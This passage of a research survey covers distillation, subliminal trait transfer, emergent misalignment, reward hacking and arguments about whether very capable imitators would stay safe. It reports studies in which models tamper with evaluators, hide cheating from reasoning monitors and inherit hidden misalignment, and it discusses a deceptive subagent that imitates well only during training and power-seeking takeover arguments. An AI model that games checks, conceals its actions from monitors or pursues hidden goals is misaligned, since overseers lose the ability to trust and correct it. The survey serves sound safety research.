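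4. A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with a high loss less likely and tokens with a low loss more likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student is equally likely to write "add" or "multiply", while the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The loss is about −0.59 for "add" and 1.61 for "multiply", so it averages 0.51 over the student's choices. This average is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

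Thinking Machines Lab drew on DAgger for this method. In DAgger, the expert gives the action it would take, but here the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose. A good token that the student never tries gets no score, so engineers usually train the student on recorded answers first.

The loss measures the probability the teacher assigns to each token, not whether the answer is right. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

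### Scores and computing costs

Thinking Machines Lab compared the two approaches on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations.

| Training | Score | Student's computation | Teacher's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers to 400,000 prompts | 60% | 3.8 × 10^20 | 8.5 × 10^20 |
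| Continuing to about 2 million prompts | About 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Switching to on-policy distillation after 400,000 | 70% | 8.2 × 10^19 | 8.4 × 10^19 |

On-policy distillation took about a ninth of the compute of further cloning if the recordings already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because nobody trained this student on 2 million prompts. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" had earlier reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. Starting from 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800.

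*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that students can exploit how the loss is summed over an answer, lowering it by cutting answers short or padding them instead of reasoning better. Thinking Machines Lab was therefore too optimistic in calling the loss "unhackable" on the grounds that a low loss always means behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability. Limiting extreme token scores reduced the problem.

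### When the teacher's guidance fails

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters under two teachers. One was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other had 7 billion parameters and slightly higher scores, but the student didn't improve at all with it.

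The researchers then used the original model as the teacher and the improved copy as the student. The copy lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Using the 7-billion-parameter teacher instead lowered the copy's score to about the same level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the copy. On-policy distillation makes a student behave more like its teacher, whether or not that improves its performance.

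The teacher's guidance also gets worse as the student's text gets longer. To measure this, Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuation improved accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 of the student's tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. When they allowed answers of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens in training, the student became unstable late in the run, and the instability started at the ends of its answers.

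DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert can name a good action wherever the learner ends up. A language model acting as the teacher may not be able to do this after thousands of tokens of a student's confused reasoning. Easy access to the teacher is little use if its answers are unreliable where the student most needs them. One remedy is to train the student on the teacher's recorded answers first, so that the student's text looks more familiar to the teacher. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the final results.

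### Asking all the questions in advance

On-policy distillation normally needs the teacher to run throughout training. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) found a way to stop running it earlier. They first train the student on the teacher's recorded answers. The student then writes one answer to each new prompt, and the teacher scores every token in these answers once. The rest of training reuses those scores and recalculates only the student's probabilities.

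For an 8-billion-parameter student, this method cut compute from 120 GPU hours to 30, including 4 for the teacher's scoring. The student scored 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5% for live distillation and 63.7% for training on recorded answers alone.

This resembles a single round of DAgger. The teacher scores the mistakes the student makes at the start, but not new ones it develops during training. Wu and colleagues prove that the live and stored versions give the same first update on average, and that the possible difference grows as the student changes. The method also performs much worse when one teacher writes the recordings and another does the scoring. In one test, this mismatch lowered Lightning OPD's score by 6.8 points and live distillation's by 3.7.

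Lightning OPD also took little compute on a harder kind of task, but it didn't repeat its good results. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. The scores below, averaged over five benchmarks, measure how closely the student's answers matched the correct ones.

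| Training | Score with a search-specialist teacher | Score with a general teacher | GPU hours with the general teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers only | 47.8 | 45.2 | Not reported |
| Then live distillation | 49.6 | 48.4 | 146.0 |
| Then Lightning OPD | 44.5 | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| Then DistOPD | 50.5 | 49.5 | 13.8 |

Lightning OPD made the student worse than it was before training. A likely reason is that it stores only the teacher's score for the recorded token at each position. If the student gives that token a 60% probability and the teacher gives it 30%, training lowers the student's figure to 30%, but the stored score doesn't show which other tokens should become more likely. With a live teacher, the student eventually tries those tokens and gets scores for them too. Sun and colleagues found that Lightning OPD made the student's choices more random, which fits this explanation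 but doesn't prove it.

Their own method, DistOPD, stores the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens at selected positions. It did slightly better than live distillation on average, at about a tenth of the cost. In this experiment, then, the student needed more detail about the teacher's probabilities but not a live teacher.

### Traits that pass through random numbers

A student can also pick up things that its engineers never meant to teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment went as follows:

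1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls.
2. This teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

A student model trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to prefer owls came to prefer owls too. As a control, a second student trained on numbers from the same model without that instruction. Misaligned behavior, such as giving harmful advice, also passed from teacher to student through numbers, code and written reasoning.

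van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to public figures. In the most striking case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The numbers themselves gave almost nothing away. A simple classifier that tried to tell a teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

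The effect was uneven, though. Some Qwen students named their teacher's favorite animal less often than the control student did, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's parameters equal the student's plus a small change δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, one small training step moves the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJδ. The dot product of this step and δ is proportional to the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative. So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

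This argument requires the two models to start from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits passed much less strongly between different models. The theorem covers only a single step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, and doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to acquire the trait.

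### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a common training shortcut that keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. A setting called the rank determines the range of changes these matrices can represent.

The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After low-rank training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead. It also mostly disappeared, with the rank-32 figure falling to 12.9%, when they removed the standard system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) that had been present in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering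 Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

These are good reasons to doubt that every student inherits its teacher's hidden traits, but they are less reassuring about students trained with LoRA, which is widely used. One student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when it was trained and answered with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. An effect that appears only under certain prompts is also easy to miss in testing. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

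### Copying a misaligned teacher

Whether harmful behavior survives ordinary distillation matters more for safety. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. Each student started as the same well-behaved model and learned from its teacher on harmless prompts. When the training used recorded answers, another AI model removed any that looked misaligned.

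With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The students' rates, in percent, were:

| Training | General requests | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's full probabilities on its recorded answers | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On general requests, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than cloning did, even though the student never trained on text written by the teacher. Removing misaligned student answers before every update discarded 15% to 20% of the answers, but the finished student was just as misaligned.

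They then separated the teacher's effect from the text's. Students trained to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the official solutions to the math problems still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The solutions were harmless, so the misalignment must have come from the probabilities. In another test, one teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring and another to write bad sports summaries. Swapping the teachers had a large effect on where the students misbehaved, while swapping the texts they worked on had little.

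Askin and colleagues used LoRA, so these rates may not hold when engineers train all the parameters, but the results suggest that a teacher can pass on its flaws through its judgments alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the same effect with even less information. The student trained on its own outputs and received only a judge model's scores, yet it acquired the judge's hidden preference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's.

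### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

Demonstrations can also be openly bad, but only on one narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another control, in which the same insecure code appeared in an educational setting and most of the effect went away. This suggests that the misalignment depends on the intent the code implies, although the difference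 was less clear in later experiments with open models.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. When trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never worked that well.

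*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 8 open models and 13 sets of bad demonstrations. It measured eight kinds of bad behavior on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average change ranged from 0.565 for the most affected model to 0.001 for the least. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect.

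The most affected model had also become less capable, which may explain part of its score. The effect had no clear relationship with model size, but the largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from code.

Domingues and colleagues also showed that a short test can miss a change. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test.

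### Whether filtering is enough

Filtering demonstrations helps when the flaw is visible in them. If engineers remove the insecure code, the student has none to copy, and the controls suggest that the broader misalignment won't appear either. But the engineers have to know what to look for, and code that looks harmless in a classroom exercise may be harmful in a product.

Hidden traits are much harder to filter out. Askin and colleagues cite studies in which subliminal learning persisted after the training text was paraphrased, and work on reward hacking in which removing the offending episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. Other researchers have stopped the transfer of animal preferences by excluding the few tokens on which the teacher and the student would differ. Excluding them does no harm when the data are random numbers, but in a real task those tokens probably contain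 much of what the student is supposed to learn.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* presents a training method that suppresses hidden traits while preserving performance. The method requires specifying which trait to suppress, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) argues that the real threat is a trait nobody has specified or tested for.

Choosing a teacher built on a different model seems to be the simplest protection against passing hidden traits to the student, but it may make distillation less effective. In Li and colleagues' first comparison, the teacher that worked was a further-trained copy of the student. The two therefore shared starting parameters, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do.

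### Whether live queries help

Querying a teacher can correct for its random errors, as the noisy-expert theorem shows, but not for a consistent flaw. If a teacher reliably prefers bad medical advice, its probabilities show that preference more precisely than a recorded answer would. That may be why the students that saw these probabilities became more misaligned than the clones.

Querying a different teacher can help. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, and all three methods brought misalignment back down to near its original level. Training with access to the teacher's probabilities worked even when the text came from the misaligned data. But the researchers knew which teacher was well-behaved because they had made the other one misaligned themselves.

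## Experiments on adding a reward to language models that imitate

Distillation copies skills from one language model to another, but the first model has to get them from somewhere. Developers usually train it in three steps:

1. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of human text.
2. It learns to predict chosen answers to prompts, which people or other models have written.
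3. It writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The first two steps are imitation. Developers call the second one supervised fine-tuning, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as closely related to behavior cloning because neither uses an explicit reward. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the reward in the third step may come from human ratings, another model's ratings, or a program that checks math answers or runs code.

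A common algorithm for the third step is GRPO. The model answers each prompt several times, and each answer gets the weight

(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers are right and a right answer scores 1, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

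### Playing by new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether a model can apply what it has learned when the task changes. In a card game, the model combined the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model gave directions as compass points in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The researchers also changed the color of the cards in the first task and the city in the second.

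They started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, and gave it some cloning first. They then continued with either more cloning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. The scores on the changed tasks, in percent, were:

| Task and change | Before | More cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
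| Cards as images, new color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation by text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation by images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation by images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More cloning made the model worse at every changed task. Reinforcement learning always helped, but by only three or four points when the card values changed. Some of that gain depended on a program that checked each attempt, gave feedback and let the model try again. With ten checks per game, the score under the new values rose by 6 points, but with one check it rose by only 0.5.

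Reinforcement learning also needed the initial cloning. Every run without it failed because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. But after too much cloning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's ability to follow a new rule.

### Better data for the clone

Two studies from 2026 suggest that cloning often does badly because it gets too little data or training. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that when reinforcement learning is compared with cloning, it typically uses eight answers per problem, while cloning uses one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. A clone trained on about 15,000 correct answers did about as well at math but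 worse on the other tasks.

When trained on 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, the clone matched reinforcement learning on the other tasks too. About 98,000 of these answers were wrong but may have contained useful reasoning steps. The best clone did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its data came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so its success still depended on a reward.

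Ren, Wang and colleagues found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) that researchers may also stop cloning too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 math solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was better at math but worse at some other tasks. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. Data quality also mattered. Training the larger model on human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered its coding score to 20.4%.

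Ren and colleagues also compared cloning with GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates. Cloning did better on all five reasoning tests. They caution that total computation wasn't equal and that GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward, so this doesn't show that cloning is better in general.

### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Cloning reached similar performance but lowered those scores substantially, most clearly after training on math.

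The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task.

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than training on demonstrations does. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and B and C are both right. Dropping A and rescaling gives B 75% and C 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest policy to the original that is always right. Training on demonstrations that always give C would also produce a policy that is always right, but its KL divergence from the original would be 2.3 instead of 0.9.

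They confirmed this in the image task, where the model had to tell even digits from odd ones and could name any even digit for an even image. When they chose the labels to keep the model as close as possible to its original behavior, cloning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

### Separating the reward from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary cloning in two ways that could explain the smaller loss of old skills. The model trains on its own outputs, and wrong answers count against it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions:

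| Method | Trains on its own outputs | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| Cloning | No | No | High |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |

Training the model on its own outputs caused the difference in results. In 1–0 Reinforce, the model writes answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained to imitate the rest, so the reward is needed only as a filter.

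Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also found that the outputs have to be fairly recent. Cloning correct answers the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

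Training on the model's own outputs may also explain the better generalization. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap between cloning and reinforcement learning to this training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained on fresh outputs learned to give shorter answers without losing accuracy, while a version trained on fixed data lost a lot of accuracy. If this explanation is right, on-policy distillation should offer some of the same benefits without a reward, because a teacher scores the student's own text.

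### Cheating on the test

When a program scores the answers, the model may learn to satisfy the program without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured this in 13 leading models, using tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a required check or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive because it covers only one family of models.

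Simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 88% without making the models less successful at the tasks. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Good behavior on easy tasks may therefore be weak evidence of what a model does when it can't find an honest solution.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced cheating. They trained four open models on hard programming problems with a checker that a program could trick into reporting a pass. When the prompt described the tricks, the models passed this checker more and more often, but their solutions almost never passed a stricter checker. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

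The cheating also spread to models that had not gone through this training. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw examples of a cheating model's code, between 52% and 85% of its submissions used the trick that spread most. The rate was 15% to 17% for Claude Opus 5 and below 1% for GPT-5.5. Code review reduced the cheating, although separate reviewing models sometimes rejected honest solutions. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion may not hold when a model works from another model's code.

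### Wider effects of reward hacking

Cheating on a programming test does limited harm by itself, but it may change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of misalignment arising from reward hacking in production training, and Hu and colleagues modeled their experiments on it. The Anthropic models learned about ways to cheat from their prompts or from documents used in earlier training, then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Hu and colleagues report that this training led the models to cheat, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues also observed misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe.

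Hu and colleagues found a different mismatch, in which models cheated in their code but left this out of their written reasoning or made it look legitimate. This happened in about 30% of cases for two of the models and nearly 100% for the other two. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss this cheating, and one that reads only the answers could miss the problem in the Anthropic study.

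Training a model on reward hacking doesn't always make it broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, although an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active. The researchers suspected subtler effects and tested for deception separately.

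### A penalty for departing from the imitator

A common safeguard is to keep the model close to the version that only imitates. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

average reward − β × average of ln(new model's probability / imitator's probability).

The second average is the KL divergence, taken over the new model's own outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues study a similar rule with a fixed budget for the divergence over the model's whole run.

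If the imitator takes an action one time in a million, making that action certain uses ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of the budget. Making the model take an action that the imitator would never take would use infinitely many units, so no budget allows it. This is an advantage over limiting how much the probabilities can change, because such a limit would let the model shift some probability to any action, however unlikely it was before.

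But the rule compares the model with an imitator, not with the person imitated. Suppose a person never makes threats, and her clone makes one 1% of the time. The clone is very accurate by the usual measure, with an average loss of 0.01 on her recorded choices. Yet if reinforcement learning raises the chance of a threat from 1% to 100%, the model's measured difference from the clone is only 4.6 units, while its difference from the person would be infinite.

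### Why new situations are the weak point

A careful imitator is most likely to make this kind of error in unfamiliar situations, because it doesn't have enough evidence to rule out behavior that the person would avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which treats every possible program as a candidate model of the demonstrator. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and the imitator's predictions are a weighted average over all programs. The argument runs as follows:

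1. Pick an event that is easy to describe and has never happened, such as the first citywide power cut.
2. For each program that predicts the demonstrator, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until the event and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
3. Both programs fit the past equally well. If the longer one has Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the shorter one's weight, however much data the imitator has seen.
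4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least a 1/2^Δ share of its predictions. The new model can switch to that policy for at most Δ bits of its budget, or about 0.69Δ units.

If Δ is 100, the switch uses at most 69 units, and it happens only once. Over a million tokens, that is less than 0.0001 units per token, so a per-token limit that looks strict may still allow the model to stop imitating humans completely.

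More data makes an event less likely to be new, but this benefit grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. However, Δ also includes the length of a program for a number that depends on the whole history, and they acknowledge that this part is harder to interpret. The proof also concerns an imitator that nobody could build.

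### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained only the teacher's side with reinforcement learning, and the reward was a second program's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 units.

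With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also removed blank lines so that more empty replies would fit into the conversation. Starting this pattern used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. With the smaller budget, the teacher was silent less consistently.

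GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, chose the original teacher over the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger one. When the conversations were made longer, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 and rose with a budget of 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

With a budget of 10, the model can always do something that the imitator does in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The experiment therefore supports their claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behavior that the imitator gives some probability but people hardly ever show. It doesn't show a model seizing control of its reward. It also differs from the theory, in which the behavior is simple because it is optimal, since silence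 was simple for another reason.

### Comparing with a more cautious imitator

The proposed repair replaces the Bayesian average with the pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it and asks for help with the remaining probability. At the railway crossing with flashing lights, candidate A crossed 0.1% of the time and candidate B 60%. An equal average crosses 30% of the time, so the penalty for making the car certain to cross is only 1.2 units. Measured against the lowest probability, the penalty is 6.9 units, the same as when measured against A, the correct description of the driver.

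As long as the true policy is among the plausible candidates, the new penalty is never weaker than a direct comparison with the demonstrator, so the car still cannot do anything she would never do. But rare actions stay rare only if the budget is small. She occasionally crosses, so a budget of 10 for the whole run would still let the car make one crossing certain.

Cohen and colleagues haven't tested the repair, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large model. A group of separately trained models might serve as the candidates, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the group covers all the relevant possibilities. The system also needs someone it can ask for help, or permission to stop.

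### What examples can't teach

Staying close to human behavior can also rule out good solutions. People can recognize a won chess game or a working cure even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. A reward for the result may therefore apply where examples of normal behavior give little guidance.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use a maze to illustrate how a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy. A few successful routes may be enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without going through walls, but learning the best policy directly requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. They tested a related idea on models that write summaries. Some models trained directly on people's preferences between summaries. Others trained on new summaries they had written themselves, ranked by a reward model that had learned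 from the same preferences. The second approach worked better, although the reward model had no extra information about what people prefer. A reward model much smaller than the summary-writing model was almost as good at picking the best summary as one of equal size, which fits the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

This advantage should be largest when checking a result is much easier than producing it. Swamy and colleagues also note that reward models don't generalize very well to unfamiliar outputs. An inaccurate reward could lead the model to solutions that any demonstrator would have had good reason to avoid.

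A model trained without a reward has no score to exploit, so its training doesn't encourage it to fool a checker. It can still copy cheating from its data, and imitation can weaken its safety in other ways. Ren and colleagues' model complied with harmful requests more often after training on long mathematical reasoning. In 67% of its responses to such requests, it rationalized helping, for example by calling the answer educational. The figure was 6% before training, and 31% after training on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed.

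Without a reward or other feedback, the model also can't discover that its demonstrators' method is worse than one they never tried. With reinforcement learning, it can discover this only if it tries the better method itself. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) points out that behavior a model rarely produces gets little training signal. If the model finds the right solution once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of eight answers will include that solution less than 0.1% of the time, so a single demonstration could save it thousands of attempts.

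## Arguments about whether very capable imitators would be safe

No experiment can yet show how an imitator capable of taking over the world would behave, so the debate about such systems relies on argument. Much of that debate concerns a short case for their safety that Cohen and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

### The central argument

Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that caused human extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. As an imitator becomes more capable, it becomes more like the people it copies, whereas a reward-trained system gets better at raising its score by any available means.

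The argument has three premises:

- The demonstrators are human.
- The imitator copies them well in the situations that matter, including any in which it could gain great power.
- Nobody trains it on a reward. This excludes the leading language models, which Cohen and colleagues class as reinforcement learning agents.

The first observation, that nobody has taken over the world, doesn't show what people would do if they could, because nobody has been able to. This doesn't matter while the imitator has only human abilities, because an imitator that produced a workable plan for world domination would be failing to imitate humans. If the imitator gets more power from another source, such as speed, the argument depends on the second observation, that few people would accept extinction. The argument is then weaker against dictatorship, because many more people might accept one if they were in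 charge.

### A planner that is slightly wrong

People plan, so a program that predicts their decisions well probably contains something like their planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the program will learn this planning only approximately. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of anything, and the imitator may learn to plan without these limits. It could then seek power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

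Cohen and Hutter answer a version of the argument in which the imitator models people as perfect planners, because "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that the data rule this out, since no recording shows anyone taking over the world to make sure they achieve a goal. A model could treat people as perfect planners in a few contexts and as ordinary humans elsewhere, but that would be more complicated than treating them as human throughout. Being close to the right explanation doesn't help a wrong one, because training scores each explanation on its own predictions. If a small change would improve those predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it.

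This works well against the perfect planner but less well against Krueger's own example. Suppose a shopkeeper plans five years ahead. Someone who planned a thousand years ahead would save and invest very differently, so the recordings would be strong evidence that the shopkeeper doesn't. They might not distinguish five years from six, but confusing the two would hardly matter. A dangerous error must have large effects but not show up in the recordings. One candidate is failing to learn a limit on ambition that affects behavior only when someone has far more power than any demonstrator had. More recordings of ordinary people wouldn't reveal that limit.

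If a network learns to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, a half-trained copy may be more dangerous than the finished one. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is. He accepts that errors in imitation may be fairly harmless, and suggests that designers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

### A model that imitates only during training

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a way in which a trained system might hide its goals. Cohen and Hutter restate the idea for an imitator:

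1. During training, the imitator's network comes to contain a subagent, a part that plans toward a goal of its own.
2. The subagent works out that poor imitation during training would lead to changes in its parameters.
3. It therefore makes the network imitate people well until training ends.
4. When the network is in use, the subagent pursues its own goal.

Recordings can't distinguish such a network from an honest one, because both predict the recordings equally well. However, Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learners, and that Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this might happen.

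They also dispute two of the steps. A subagent would survive training only if it helped the network predict people. To do that, it needs to know how its choices affect the current computation, but it doesn't need to know that the computation runs on a machine on Earth or that its parameters will still exist after the next update. So they see little reason for the beliefs in step 2 to arise.

Their other objection concerns step 3. The network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, and a constant "yes" would work just as well. Each update would therefore tend to repurpose the subagent's parameters for something more useful. The subagent can't protect thousands of parameters from change when its only real choice is whether to approve.

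Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the subagent shares all its parameters with the part that predicts people, updates can't simply replace it. Cohen and Hutter still expect the subagent to decay, much as a network that can identify both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if training continued on pictures alone.

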